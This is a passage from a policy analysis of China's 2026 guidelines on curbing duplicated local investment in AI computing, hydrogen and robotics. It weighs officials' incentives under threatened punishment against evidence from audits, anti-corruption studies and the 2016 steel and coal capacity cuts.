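The most detailed follow-up came on 20 October, when Ren Zhongbao (任中保), deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, spoke at a press conference. Ren quoted the promise to hold people responsible for major losses, and said that central and local governments must therefore study projects thoroughly and avoid careless spending. This suggests that "blind" investment means investing without first studying a project properly. Ren did not explain who would judge the studies or what penalty a careless official would face.

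Ren called the ban on policy abuse a bottom line and said the NDRC would press local governments to follow the rules of the unified national market and respect the existing limits on involution and predatory investment attraction. This description of abuse is probably narrower than the NDRC's 9 October explanation, which also included copycat projects. A city that copies its neighbours' projects without offering a banned subsidy or tax break may well stay within the existing limits.

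Hydrogen is likely to be the first industry in which the NDRC goes beyond warnings. Ren said the agency was drafting a plan because investment in parts of the industry was running hot. It would weigh national needs, the maturity of the technology and local resources before deciding where major projects should go. All 31 provinces name hydrogen in their plans for 2026–2030, so under a serious plan the NDRC would have to tell some of them not to build. The October guidelines do not do this for any industry. The NDRC does not seem to have published the hydrogen plan by early December.

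It also promised to make provincial planning agencies control the specialised plans that cities and counties write for new industries. Duplication between cities has grown quickly. Yicai reported that 257 cities named the low-altitude economy or general aviation in their latest broad five-year plans, up from 23 in the previous round. Those broad plans are already out, but provinces can still remove weak projects from the specialised plans that follow. They may be reluctant to, because a province's growth figures depend on what its cities build.

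In the 9 October interview, the NDRC told local governments to use the campaign on political achievements to "strictly" correct rushes and duplicated projects. The campaign had formally ended in July.

The authorities were more active on debt. *China Names and Shames Local Officials Over Hidden Debt Violations* (Cheng, 2026) reports that on 11 September, four weeks before the guidelines appeared, the CCDI and the finance ministry published six cases of officials held to account for hidden local debt. Hidden debt is easier to punish than a bad investment in robots because the borrowing is itself a violation, whether or not the project succeeds.

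### Markets and economists

Chinese AI shares fell in October. On 29 October CNA's *Has China's AI bubble burst?* (2026) reported that the downturn had raised concerns about valuations and profits, though analysts did not think it necessarily threatened China's wider AI ambitions. There is little reason to attribute the fall to the guidelines. They restrain officials rather than shareholders, and they include a promise to help good technology companies list. Xinhua published them at 6 p.m. on a Friday, after the Shanghai exchange had closed, so any direct reaction should have appeared on Monday 12 October. A fall later in the month could have many other causes.

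Economists in China mostly welcomed the document. Fu Yifu, in China Daily's *Top-level policies to boost new quality productive forces* (2026), argued that it came at a critical time because property and infrastructure were bringing diminishing returns while new sources of growth were still developing. That is a good reason for the plan, but it also helps explain why Beijing is reluctant to restrain the new industries very tightly.

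Zhong Huiyong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Teng Tai of the WANB New Economy Institute were more critical of local governments in interviews excerpted in China Daily's *Guidelines address gap between ‘old’ and ‘new’ sectors* (2026). In the excerpts, which do not distinguish between the two speakers, they say capital and policy support are concentrated in a few emerging industries, where they inflate asset prices. They advise local governments not to rush into fashionable industries or substitute subsidies for market competition. They also say that judging industries by productivity would get officials away from the labels "old" and "new".

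The same interviewees play down the surplus of computing power. They argue that AI computing serves every industry and crosses regional borders, so nobody can judge whether there is too much by looking at one place. This is sound for a centre in Gansu with good chips and customers in Shanghai, but not for a centre whose chips nobody wants to use, because it cannot attract customers from any region.

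Economists outside China seem to have published little specifically about the promise to punish. The promise raises an old question in the economics of crime, which is how likely a penalty must be before it changes what people do.

### What a mayor would weigh

Suppose a mayor is deciding whether to build a computing centre. The mayor values the better chance of promotion it would bring at 10 points, and counts expulsion from the Party and prosecution as a loss of 100 points. If *G* is the career gain, *p* the chance of punishment and *C* the loss from punishment, the mayor builds when *G* is greater than *p* × *C*. In this example, the mayor builds if the chance of punishment is below 10 percent.

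Several things must all happen before the mayor suffers:

- The centre makes a major loss (a 50 percent chance).
- The owner records the loss instead of keeping the centre in its accounts at the purchase price (60 percent).
- Investigators open a case against the mayor, who by then works elsewhere (30 percent).
- They decide that the investment was blind (50 percent).

Multiplying the four gives 4.5 percent. If the punishment would come about eight years later, the mayor may treat it as only two-thirds as bad as an immediate one, or 67 points. The expected penalty is then 4.5 percent of 67 points, or about 3 points, so the mayor builds.

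| Situation | Chance of punishment | Expected cost, in points | Does the mayor build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.5% | 3.0 | Yes |
| Lifetime responsibility doubles the chance of a case to 60% | 9.0% | 6.0 | Yes |
| A fixed loss threshold raises the chance of blame to 90% | 8.1% | 5.4 | Yes |
| Both changes | 16.2% | 10.8 | No |
| Both changes, but the penalty is a warning worth 5 points | 16.2% | 0.5 | Yes |

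The numbers are invented, but multiplying them is realistic because investigators need every step to succeed. One weak step therefore protects the mayor even if Beijing strengthens the others.

Transfers mainly affect the third step. A local discipline body may hesitate to pursue someone who now holds a higher post, and the successor may prefer to keep a bad project quiet. But the CCDI's June cases showed that a transfer does not guarantee safety. Lifetime responsibility makes such cases more likely by removing the excuse that the official has left. For a mayor who broke no rules, however, the last probability in the calculation is zero under Document 13, so lifetime responsibility makes no difference.

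It helps that the October wording does not require a breach, but the wording is vague, so the last step is uncertain. A vague rule can frighten cautious officials more than a clear one would, because they cannot tell how much risk is safe. Confident officials may instead assume they will not be punished, especially if they know of many failed projects and no punishments.

A rush also makes each official less likely to be punished. If twenty centres fail and investigators have the staff for two cases, each official's chance of facing one falls to 10 percent, and the expected penalty in the example drops from 3 points to 1. Punishment therefore deters least when many cities make the same mistake, which is when restraint is most needed. Investigators could partly solve this by announcing in advance that they will investigate the last cities to join.

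Beijing could instead reduce what mayors gain from investing. If a new computing centre were worth only 2 points to a mayor's career, the original 4.5 percent chance of punishment would be enough to deter the mayor from building it, without more investigations. The campaign on political achievements is meant to reduce this gain. But a mayor who stays out of AI may also fear looking slow to follow Beijing, and the 10 points include the benefit of avoiding that criticism.

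### What audits and crackdowns have achieved elsewhere and in China

Brazil offers some of the best evidence that investigations deter officials, because its government chose municipalities for audits by public lottery. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared municipalities that had been audited before with those facing their first audit. Corruption was 8 percent lower in the previously audited group, a useful but modest reduction. The paper attributes this mostly to fear of legal and other non-electoral penalties, since the audits also made later legal action more likely.

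*Is Corruption Good for Your Health?* (Lichand, Lopes and Medeiros, 2016), another study of the Brazilian programme, compared types of health spending that were more and less exposed to the audits. Overbilling and rigged purchasing fell, but spending fell so much that the number of hospital beds and vaccination coverage also declined. Local officials had either lost their reason to buy things or become afraid of making paperwork mistakes. A fall in spending might be what Beijing wants in an industry with too many factories, but it would harm a laboratory that needs equipment.

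*Corruption and Firms* (Colonnelli and Prem, 2022) found that economic activity rose after the Brazilian audits, particularly in industries that depend on dealings with the government. This suggests that a crackdown can make room for companies without connections to local officials, and that it need not reduce useful private investment even when it makes officials more careful with public money.

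Evidence from China is also mixed. *Busting the "Princelings"* (2019), by Ting Chen and James Kung, examined more than a million land sales by local governments between 2004 and 2016. Companies linked to Politburo members paid 55 to 60 percent less than comparable buyers. This favouritism fell by roughly a third to two-fifths in provinces that central inspectors had visited or where Xi had appointed a new Party secretary. The result is relevant because cheap land is one of the main tools for attracting investment, but it concerns only discounts for well-connected buyers. Corruption investigators may find nothing wrong in a city that offers every robot maker equally cheap land.

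Erik Wang (2022), in *Frightened Mandarins*, found that anti-corruption investigations made Chinese local officials propose fewer land development projects. Wang interprets this as a chilling effect on the bureaucracy. Counting projects does not show how many of the missing ones would have been wasteful, so the finding supports both sides. Fear can clearly reduce local investment, but it may discourage all projects rather than just the worst ones.

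The evidence on debt accountability is less systematic. Xi called for lifetime responsibility for local government debt at a national financial conference in July 2017. Nine years later, national auditors were still finding new hidden debt, some of it inside state-owned companies, and the CCDI was still publishing cases. Lifetime responsibility did not stop hidden borrowing. It may have slowed it, but the policy covered the whole country, so researchers have no exempt cities to use as a comparison.

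The studies of Brazil and land sales also deal mostly with conduct that officials know is wrong. Blind investment is harder to deter because an official may believe in the project. None of this research tests whether punishing officials for honest but foolish investments prevents more of them, so the October promise goes beyond the evidence.

### Steel and coal after 2016

China has had more success against overcapacity when it has limited capacity directly. In February 2016 the State Council ordered the steel industry to close 100 million to 150 million tonnes of annual capacity within five years. Coal mines had to close about 500 million tonnes of capacity within three to five years and merge or reduce about another 500 million. The State Council also banned new steel capacity and suspended approval of new coal mines, in principle for three years.

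The central government then divided the work among provinces and companies, and inspectors checked whether the listed furnaces and mines had closed. The government also set aside 100 billion yuan for the closures, mainly to help workers who lost their jobs. Officials expected about 1.8 million steel and coal workers to need new work or other support, so the fund came to roughly 56,000 yuan per worker. Local leaders therefore had money to offer angry employees when they closed a mill.

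By the government's count, steelmakers closed more than 65 million tonnes of capacity in 2016 and had reached the upper end of their target, 150 million tonnes, by the end of 2018, two years early. Inspectors separately shut illegal induction furnaces with about 140 million tonnes of capacity, which melted scrap into poor-quality steel and were mostly missing from the official statistics. Steel prices and profits recovered.

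However, recorded steel output rose from about 804 million tonnes in 2015 to 928 million in 2018. Some of the closed furnaces had already been idle, and the remaining mills used more of their capacity. Legal mills also took over sales from the illegal furnaces, so recorded output grew faster than actual output. The campaign therefore did much more to raise utilisation and prices than to shrink the industry.

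A central limit can easily go too far, as one on coal production did in 2016. The authorities told mines to plan for 276 working days a year instead of 330. Supply tightened, coal prices rose by more than half during the year, and officials had to relax the limit before winter.

Investigators in the campaign used punishment to enforce specific bans. In late 2016 the State Council investigated Huada, a company in Jiangsu that made illegal steel, and Anfeng, which had built new capacity in Hebei despite the ban. More than 100 officials faced penalties, including a vice-governor in each province. Investigators could prove these cases by inspecting the furnaces, without having to forecast steel demand.

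An earlier case suggests that punishment achieves less without such limits. In 2004 the central government halted a steelworks project by the private company Tieben in Changzhou, Jiangsu. Local officials had helped split the project, planned to produce about 8.4 million tonnes a year, into 22 smaller ones, which avoided central approval. The authorities punished eight officials and presented the case as a national warning. China's steel output still roughly tripled over the next ten years. Much of that growth met real demand from construction, but the case clearly did not deter other cities from investing in steel.

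Beijing cannot easily repeat the 2016 campaign in the new industries. Steel was an old industry with known plants, a standard product and demand forecasts that fell within a reasonable range. The state owned many of the largest mills and most of the big coal companies, so it could order their managers to close capacity and find work for some of the staff elsewhere in the group. Private mills were harder to control, but inspectors knew what to count there too.

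Humanoid robot capacity has no standard unit comparable to a tonne of steel. A workshop that assembles 1,000 simple robots a year for exhibitions would count as having the same capacity as one that makes 1,000 skilled factory robots, although perhaps only the second has customers. Most robot makers are private companies, and nobody knows which of the 230 or more will produce the best machine. If the government had limited the industry to its existing makers in 2025, it might have prevented a few useless factories, but it might also have kept out the company that would have solved the reliability problem.

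Computing centres are more like steel mills, since officials can count their cards and inspect their buildings. But a national cap on the number of cards would treat a Huawei cluster with a waiting list the same as an idle cluster of a lesser brand. Requiring a purchase agreement before construction, as the NDRC has considered, is a better limit because it checks that a centre has a customer without capping total capacity. The state has less reason to cap chip plants while advanced production falls short of demand.

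The new industries also have an advantage over steel in that officials can still stop factories before they are built. This is much easier than closing them after workers have moved to the town and banks have lent the money. That is an argument for using the State Council's power under Document 13 to pause approvals early, in the few cases where officials can measure capacity and see that existing plants lack orders.

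### Fear of blame and the rules that excuse failure

Defenders of ambitious investment worry that officials threatened with punishment will do nothing. Nobody can see the opportunity a mayor loses by rejecting a good company, but backing a bad one can leave an empty building. The same fear of blame leads many government investment funds to demand buy-back clauses.

Some analysts think China is too cautious even about financial bubbles. In July 2026, *Trump or trap* (Wu 2026) reported their view that risk-averse financial policy was sending capital to Wall Street, and that Beijing should encourage "good bubbles" to promote growth. A bubble can leave something useful, such as trained engineers or a network that later companies use. The argument is stronger for private shareholders who choose the risk than for a county that borrows for a computing centre, because the county's residents have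 no say and the chips lose value within a few years.

Punishment could deter the mayor from useful projects. Suppose a city considers an early fusion laboratory that has a 70 percent chance of failing but would be extremely valuable if it worked. With lifetime responsibility and a fixed loss threshold, the mayor has about a 23 percent chance of being punished, and the expected penalty is 15 points. The mayor refuses, although the country might gain from trying.

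Fault-tolerance rules (容错机制) are meant to prevent this. In 2018 the Central Committee's General Office told Party bodies to distinguish honest mistakes from misconduct, building on Xi's three distinctions. Investigators should consider an official's motives, the circumstances, the procedures followed, the seriousness of the error, its consequences and any effort to recover the loss. An official who acted for the public good, consulted properly and tried to limit the damage can receive a lighter penalty or none. The rules do not cover bribery or knowing violations of a ban.

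In the fusion example, if these rules cut the chance of blame in the last step from 90 percent to 10 percent, the overall chance of punishment falls to 2.5 percent. The expected loss falls to less than 2 points, so the mayor can go ahead.

Investment funds apply the same idea to a portfolio. Some local rules go further than the State Council's 2025 guidance. In 2024 a development district in Guangzhou allowed its funds to lose all the money they put into a single seed or angel investment, which backs a company at its earliest stages. Managers still have to follow the investment procedures.

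Accepting such losses makes sense only if the companies fail for different reasons. If a fund backs ten robot makers and the robot market does poorly, most of them may fail together. The manager could defend each investment and still lose most of the city's money. A good rule would therefore also take into account how much of the fund went into one crowded industry.

Gao, the Sushang Bank researcher who proposed separate treatment for future industries, also wants government funds to separate commercial investments from those made for policy reasons. Fund managers would face long-term evaluation, with an explicit tolerance for risk. This would make it harder for a city to excuse a commercial failure by calling it a contribution to national strategy, or to punish a manager for losing money on a project the city had insisted on.

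Fault tolerance conflicts with the October promise because it mainly concerns the official's motives and procedures, while the promise concerns major losses from a rush or blind investment. A mayor who sincerely copied a neighbouring city, paid for a feasibility study and obtained every signature could be innocent under fault tolerance but guilty under the promise.

Ren's emphasis on thorough study could make this worse if investigators accept the paperwork at face value, because a consultant hired by the city has little reason to advise against the project the mayor wants. In the calculation, good paperwork would then give an ordinary computing centre the same protection as the fusion laboratory. The expected penalty for building the centre would fall to about 1 point, so the mayor would go ahead with a project that the threat of punishment was meant to prevent.

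The two policies can work together if whether officials are excused for a failure depends on the kind of risk they took. Zhong and Teng ask for tolerance of failure in research and development, where nobody can know the result without trying. A standard computing centre fails mainly because it lacks customers, and its backers can check for customers before they build. Officials could deserve generous protection when an experiment fails, but almost none when they did not check for customers first.

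They would also need to know in advance which kind of project they had. At present, the Party bodies that investigate a loss usually decide this afterwards, and a cautious mayor cannot rely on their sympathy years later. A city could instead register a risky project as an experiment before spending any money, setting a maximum loss and stages at which the project must stop if the technology fails. The October guidelines neither require nor forbid this.
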